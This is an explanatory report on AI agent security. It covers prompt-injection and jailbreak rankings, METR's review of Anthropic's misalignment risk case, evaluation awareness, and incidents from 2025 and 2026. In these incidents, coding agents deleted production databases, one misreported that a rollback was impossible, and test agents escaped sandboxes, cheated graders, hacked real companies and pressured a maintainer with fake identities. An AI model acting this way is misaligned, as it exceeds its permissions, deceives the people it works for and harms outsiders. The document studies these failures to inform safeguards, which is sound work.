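A developer choosing between two models mainly needs to know which is harder to hijack, and the tests are much better at measuring that. The same 1,810 attacks succeeded about three times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Astra. In the contest that CAISI analysed, attacks that worked against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work against the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. This suggests that the ranking reflects a real difference in resistance. Resistance did not rise uniformly with capability, so the most capable model is not necessarily the hardest to hijack.

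Jailbreak tests show a similar spread. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. A ranking can mislead if one developer has trained its model on the test's attacks, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private.

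Testers can also find faults in time to fix them. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after internal testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when its separate biological filters were off. SecureBio, an outside tester, reported the fault on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request before releasing the model on 17 November. Variants with all their production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer and the other layers covered it.

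Repeated tests can also reveal when a new version is worse than the old one (a regression). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted when these models refuse high-risk requests after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks fall. Even an easy test is worth keeping to catch regressions. If every recent model resists nearly all of an old set of attacks, the set can no longer rank them, but a sudden drop from 99% to 90% after an update would still be a clear warning. The developer of the email assistant could keep such a set and rerun it after every change to the model, the tools or the instructions.

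## What an outside review made of one company's safety evidence: METR and Anthropic

Hijacking tests measure whether a model obeys an attacker, but a model could also cause harm without one, by pursuing something its developer and users never wanted. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment in its own strongest models was low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk, agreed in October, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It had much less confidence in their training or in Anthropic's safeguards.

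### Three grounds for calling a model safe

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a given harm, that it is not disposed to, or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic (2025) used these arguments in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, stating for each route to catastrophe how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its goals and propensities, and the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour.

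The same grounds apply to an accountant who handles a firm's money. The accountant may not know how to hide a theft, may be honest, or may face an auditor who would notice. Learning more about the firm's books removes the first restraint, even if nothing else changes.

Each ground needs its own evidence. Developers measure capability by giving the model difficult tasks. They judge its disposition through an alignment assessment, in which testers put the model in many situations and look for unwanted behaviour. Developers also need to know how much of the model's activity the safeguards cover and how often they catch a problem.

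### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. It considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and undermining decisions in a major government. Mowshowitz's claim-by-claim commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code.

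Anthropic breaks the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

expected harm = P × H × U

P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it, and U is the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. A model's disposition mainly affects P, its capabilities mainly affect H, and the safeguards determine U. Anthropic gives ratings in words instead of numbers.

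| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, because Anthropic has observed it | low | low |
| Unknown and severe, across a broad range of inputs | very low | not rated | somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular contexts | low, combined with H | low, combined with P | low |

Anthropic bases the "very low" in the second row on four kinds of evidence. Earlier models with similar training showed no such misalignment. Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave did so in ways that were easy to notice. Anthropic also considers it unlikely that the new models' training produced hidden misalignment, and its alignment assessment found none.

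The low ratings for U in the first and third rows depend largely on monitoring. Anthropic expects that a model causing harm inside the company would usually have to try more than once, that monitoring would cover many of those attempts and catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem. Mowshowitz doubts this because Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt might not stand out.

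Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The evidence is that the models did poorly in tests of reasoning and acting without leaving visible signs. If the claim is false, a clean alignment assessment is weaker evidence and monitoring catches less, so P and U both rise. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic put P at 1% and U at 10%, for a product of 0.1%. If strong covert capabilities meant that the true values were 10% and 90%, the product would be 9%, or 90 times as high. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first did.

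Taken at face value, the claims would support a rating of "very low", the rating Anthropic gave in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic chose "low" in August because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz thinks this was right, since even someone who finds each claim plausible should allow that the whole argument could be wrong.

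### METR's verdict

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They gave the three grounds very different weight:

- **Capability** was their main reason for agreeing. They thought the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe in the ways Anthropic described.
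- **Disposition** added much less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- **Safeguards** also added less than Anthropic's public evidence suggested, because the internal version contained examples that made the monitoring look weaker.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the rating, but they were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a "low" rating is weak evidence that a model is safe if the method would probably give a dangerous model the same rating.

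In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because evidence that appeared after the model's release again suggested limits on what the model could do. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

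### Why the capability ground weakens

METR measures capability partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, and it would have slightly more than doubled between Anthropic's cut-off date of 15 July and METR's publication of these figures on 20 November.

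These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so the trend does not directly measure a model's ability to sabotage research or deceive a monitor. But many of Anthropic's eight routes require long, reliable work. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harm that needs extended, dependable and undetected work, and less against harm from a single action. Longer time horizons weaken the reassurance about harm that needs extended work.

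Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. To show that a model cannot do something, a developer needs a task that the model fails, and such tasks become harder to build and check as models improve. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, which is that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026, after receiving much more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

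If limited capability no longer justifies confidence, the "low" rating will have to depend on disposition and safeguards, for which Jurkovic and colleagues found much weaker evidence. A later model could therefore be harder to call safe than Mythos 5 even if it behaved better.

### Monitoring and the withheld examples

Some of Anthropic's internal safeguards, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes, block an action before it happens. Others search the logs afterwards. These searches can expose a pattern of sabotage in time to repair the damage, but only the blocking safeguards help against harm that is both fast and irreversible.

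Jurkovic and colleagues rated the monitoring lower than a public reader would because they saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. Someone judging only the public evidence would therefore probably be too optimistic about U. The company can have good reasons to withhold details, since a precise account of the monitoring's weak points could help someone exploit them. But outsiders then have to rely on the reviewer's judgement.

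The public record also gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Its search of about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised internet activity this summer also missed a set of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing runs while assembling transcripts for METR, and that one of them contained a fourth incident. The outside review was therefore useful before METR had published anything about those transcripts. A wider search, which started from 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious.

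### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It weakens an alignment assessment because a model may behave well in a test and differently in use.

Anthropic's view is that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz objects that dangerous models are the most likely to hide their behaviour, so awareness weakens the test most when the model is dangerous. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes. If the assessment would expose 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If most misaligned models recognise the test and behave well, so that the assessment exposes only 20% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to 1.6%.

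In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better on agents' transcripts than on chats. The models are old by now, and the study measured only recognition, which may not change how a model behaves.

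Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. This is evidence that awareness can make test results look better than they should, though suppressing part of a model's activity may also have other effects.

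Developers can try to make tests look more like real work, suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, or watch how the model behaves in a limited internal release. Mowshowitz considers a properly monitored internal release valuable because the model is doing real work. This evidence about the model's disposition depends on good monitoring, so doubts about the safeguards affect it too.

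Outside evaluators have repeatedly raised the issue of models recognising that they are being tested. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but recommended more research on this evaluation awareness. METR's main disagreement, according to its summary of that review (2026), was that such awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one of the institute's tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or greater awareness of being tested would produce that improvement, but only better training would make the models safer to use.

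### Anthropic's side, and METR's independence

Anthropic concedes much of this. Its report acknowledges that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, evaluation awareness might be more common, and misalignment limited to certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful. Anthropic disclosed these doubts, so METR's criticism concerns how much they should lower confidence in the argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes this summer's incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

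Anthropic commented on METR's draft before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the wording and method in response, but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The veto still matters for anyone reading a series of such reviews, because a company with that right could publish the favourable ones and block the rest.

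A later announcement, on 15 October, gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic still let METR publish only part of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers.

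*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Such ties would be a concern in a financial auditor. METR's published criticism shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic on the quality of evidence, but not whether it would be as willing to reject a rating.

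*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning. The October review could do little of this because it started from a document that Anthropic had written.

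### What a customer can take from the review

METR's review gives someone building an email assistant on an Anthropic model an informed outside opinion on whether the models covered were likely to cause a catastrophe in July 2026, and a warning not to treat alignment training as a proven safeguard. If a model sometimes takes harmful actions to finish a narrow task, the developer can prepare by limiting the assistant's permissions and adding a gate for payments.

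The rating is a poor guide to the assistant's risks. Anthropic was assessing catastrophes, and the theft of a month's rent is far below that threshold. The eight routes do not include a stranger's email that redirects a payment. Anthropic's definition also leaves out honest mistakes, such as paying the wrong Ana, so a model could cause both kinds of loss every week without changing the rating.

The safeguards also differ. Anthropic's monitoring appendix describes how the company monitors models used internally. A customer's assistant runs with the customer's own tools, logs and approval rules, which METR did not examine. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use, but thinks it is only "somewhat likely" to be able to mitigate such harm from outside use.

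METR relied mostly on evidence that the model's capabilities were limited, which helps this customer least. A model that may be unable to sabotage a research programme without detection can still easily send 500 dollars to the wrong account, because this takes only one valid call to a `transfer` tool. The customer therefore has to depend on the model's disposition and on any controls between the call and the bank.

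## Agents with more access than intended: incidents of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' live databases. Both agents could reach far more than their tasks required, and no check stopped the commands. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations. No outside attacker was involved in any of these incidents, and the agents were trying to complete tasks that their users or testers had set.

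### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds and runs applications from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been using it for nine days when it deleted his app's database, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's company SaaStr, reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

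The agent still had direct access to the production database, which held the live business data. SaaStr had not realised that different versions of the app shared one database. When some queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

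The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

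Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and offered a refund, as reported in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The company improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. It also separated development from production. In new apps, changes go to a development database, and the developer has to move them into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The two kinds of database have run on different infrastructure since December 2025, according to Replit's current documentation.

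### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. According to a blog post on Bubbles, PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete production volumes.

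An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds with a single request. Railway, which stored the data, did not ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so both were lost. PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. The data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

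The Verge warns that some of the details come from the agent's own explanation. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model can write a plausible confession that does not describe what caused its commands, so the permissions and the missing data are much better evidence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His complaints suggest that Railway should require confirmation before a deletion, store backups elsewhere, and issue tokens that work in only one environment.

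### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The most serious test incident began with ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access but could use a shared service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service, which let them leave messages for one another and get online.

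Some agents then broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also took full control of an OpenAI research cluster. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

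Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a lot to the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. Most of the agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

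An agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first mistook this for authorisation and continued. A guardrail that accepted any text as consent would fail in the same way. LeanGuard avoids this by accepting consent only from a record the agent does not control.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing before the people leading the response understood what the agents had been doing. An alert exposed the break-in on 19 July, about a week after it began.

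The company has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly, so that compromising one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It also requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

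METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster that ended on 19 July.

### Irregular's test environment

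OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access at three organisations. All six involved an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The agents had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

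In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that lost credentials as a result. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

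Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it still blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness. The second account fits the record better, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued after identifying the company as real.

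OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website from Irregular's environment. Meta disclosed an incident of its own on 5 August, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) that questions Meta's safeguards. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a security flaw at another company. One unnamed source told Mann (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that the model had changed that company's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident and promised a full retrospective.

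Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes these incidents to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic's account is only partly consistent with this, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios, but all three depended on the same unintended internet access. The disclosures are therefore not independent evidence of how often developers fail to contain their agents. They do show that models from several developers will attack a real system when they believe it is part of the exercise.

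Irregular says that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring helped little because the agents were supposed to carry out attacks, so most monitors would flag nearly everything they did.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, it asks outside testers to confirm that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording stated that the model had no access, which was false when the connection was open and gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

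### AISI's 122 runs

AISI used seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

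| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are poor estimates of how each model behaves in general, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering help and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI also warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

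In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Elsewhere, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that several attempts failed only because people were alert.

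The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also went outside the range in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task, so the error was not the whole cause.

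The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, after unusual data left a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also require a specific reason for granting internet access.

### Which control would have acted

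A schema probably would not have stopped any of these actions, because the deletion requests and the commands that reached outside systems were all valid. The other answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts, except for the two attributed to a company.

| Incident | Model-based guardrail | Rule-based gate | Prior test | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | probably, as the user had forbidden changes | yes, with a rule against changes during a freeze | possibly | yes |
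| PocketOS | possibly, if it knew the volume was in production | yes, at Railway's interface | yes, by testing the token | yes |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | yes for many actions, according to OpenAI | only if the agents could not bypass it | OpenAI's sandbox tests missed the flaws | partly |
| Irregular's environment | yes, according to Anthropic | yes, with a list of permitted addresses | yes, by testing the connection | yes |
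| AISI | possibly | yes, for uploads and messages | possibly | yes |

OpenAI has the most detailed evidence for model-based guardrails. It ran its Auto-review system on records from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a new test based on ExploitGym, running the models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

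These figures probably overstate how well the safeguards would work in the next incident. OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. Replaying old records also does not show what the agents would have done after being blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent. Anthropic's statement that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour is even weaker evidence, because it gives no test result. But the companies could have had some protection with little extra effort, since they had already built these safeguards and chose to run the tests without them. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the developers had not monitored their models in real time.

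In the PocketOS incident, the position of a rule-based gate would have mattered most. A gate on Cursor's named tools might have missed a request sent by another route, which is the problem of complete mediation. Railway's interface received every deletion request, so a rule there could have refused to delete a production volume without separate confirmation. Confirmation from a person would have been better than confirmation the agent could supply itself, which would have added nothing. However, the evidence on approval prompts suggests that people should be asked only rarely.

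AISI's agents needed to download tools but not to publish code or write to strangers, so a gate could have allowed downloads and blocked the other two actions. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends human approval for code changes and outside messages. In AISI's case, nobody reviewed the malicious code until it reached the stranger it was meant to deceive.

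Some useful tests would not have involved a model. PocketOS could have tried its domain token on a disposable volume, and Irregular could have checked whether a test machine could open an outside web page. These tests take little effort and give the same result each time. Predicting whether an agent will obey a code freeze is much harder, because it may obey a hundred times and then fail.

### Limiting the damage

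A guardrail makes a harmful action less likely, while permissions limit how bad the action can be. Let A be the set of actions that an agent's credentials allow, and L(a) the loss from action a. Whatever the model generates, the loss from one action is at most

max L(a), over all a in A

The principle of least privilege limits the damage an agent can do by giving it only the access its task needs. If PocketOS's token had only been able to manage domains, the worst result would have been a broken web address. Developers can narrow a credential by action (read but not delete), by environment (staging but not production) and by time (one hour instead of indefinitely). They also have to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach, because it can use any password it finds.

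Separating test and production systems applies the same idea to whole environments. Replit's users had no such separation. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked in both staging and production, so it did not keep them separate. A cyber range also needs a boundary, which protects outsiders as well. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, so if an employee forgets a setting, the connection stays closed.

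Backups limit the loss when an agent deletes something. If a company copies its database every six hours and the copies survive, a deletion destroys at most six hours of new data, although restoring the rest may take longer. The copies need separate storage and a separate credential, or the same command can delete them too, as happened at PocketOS. The owner should also practise restoring them. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but he could easily have lost it by believing the agent when it said otherwise.

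None of this helps much with irreversible harm. Restoring a backup does not recover the credentials that agents took from Hugging Face, or a client list that an email assistant has sent to a stranger. Even with least privilege, an agent can do harm with its legitimate permissions. An assistant that pays bills can pay the wrong one, but the user could limit the loss by giving it a separate bank account that holds only the month's bill money.

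The bound on losses also assumes that the software enforcing the permissions works. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents still got out through previously unknown flaws. An email assistant is unlikely to do this by mistake, but an agent skilled at finding security flaws might add actions to A that its developers never granted, so one boundary is not enough to contain it.

### Failures that reach the news

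All these cases are known because something went wrong and somebody reported it. When a gate stops an agent from deleting a database, usually nobody writes about it. Incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how well controls work.

If 1,000 companies run agents without a gate and 100 run them with one, and 1% of each group loses a database, the news will carry eleven stories, ten of them about companies without a gate. The gate will seem to help, even though both groups failed at the same rate. News coverage can also make a gate look less effective than it is. If a gate prevented 50 deletions and missed one, the public would probably hear only about the one it missed.

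Many failures also go unnoticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists disclosures made within about three weeks of each other about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their timing partly reflects when people searched, so it is weak evidence that agents became more dangerous that summer.

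The reports that give a total number of runs are more useful, but their rates differ widely. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised action in about one in 12. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and set long, difficult tasks, whereas Anthropic's total covered every cybersecurity run in which a model could have got online. The counts also differ because AISI included failed attempts. To measure the rate for its own agents, a company would have to log every action they proposed, including those its controls blocked, and check a sample of those the controls allowed.
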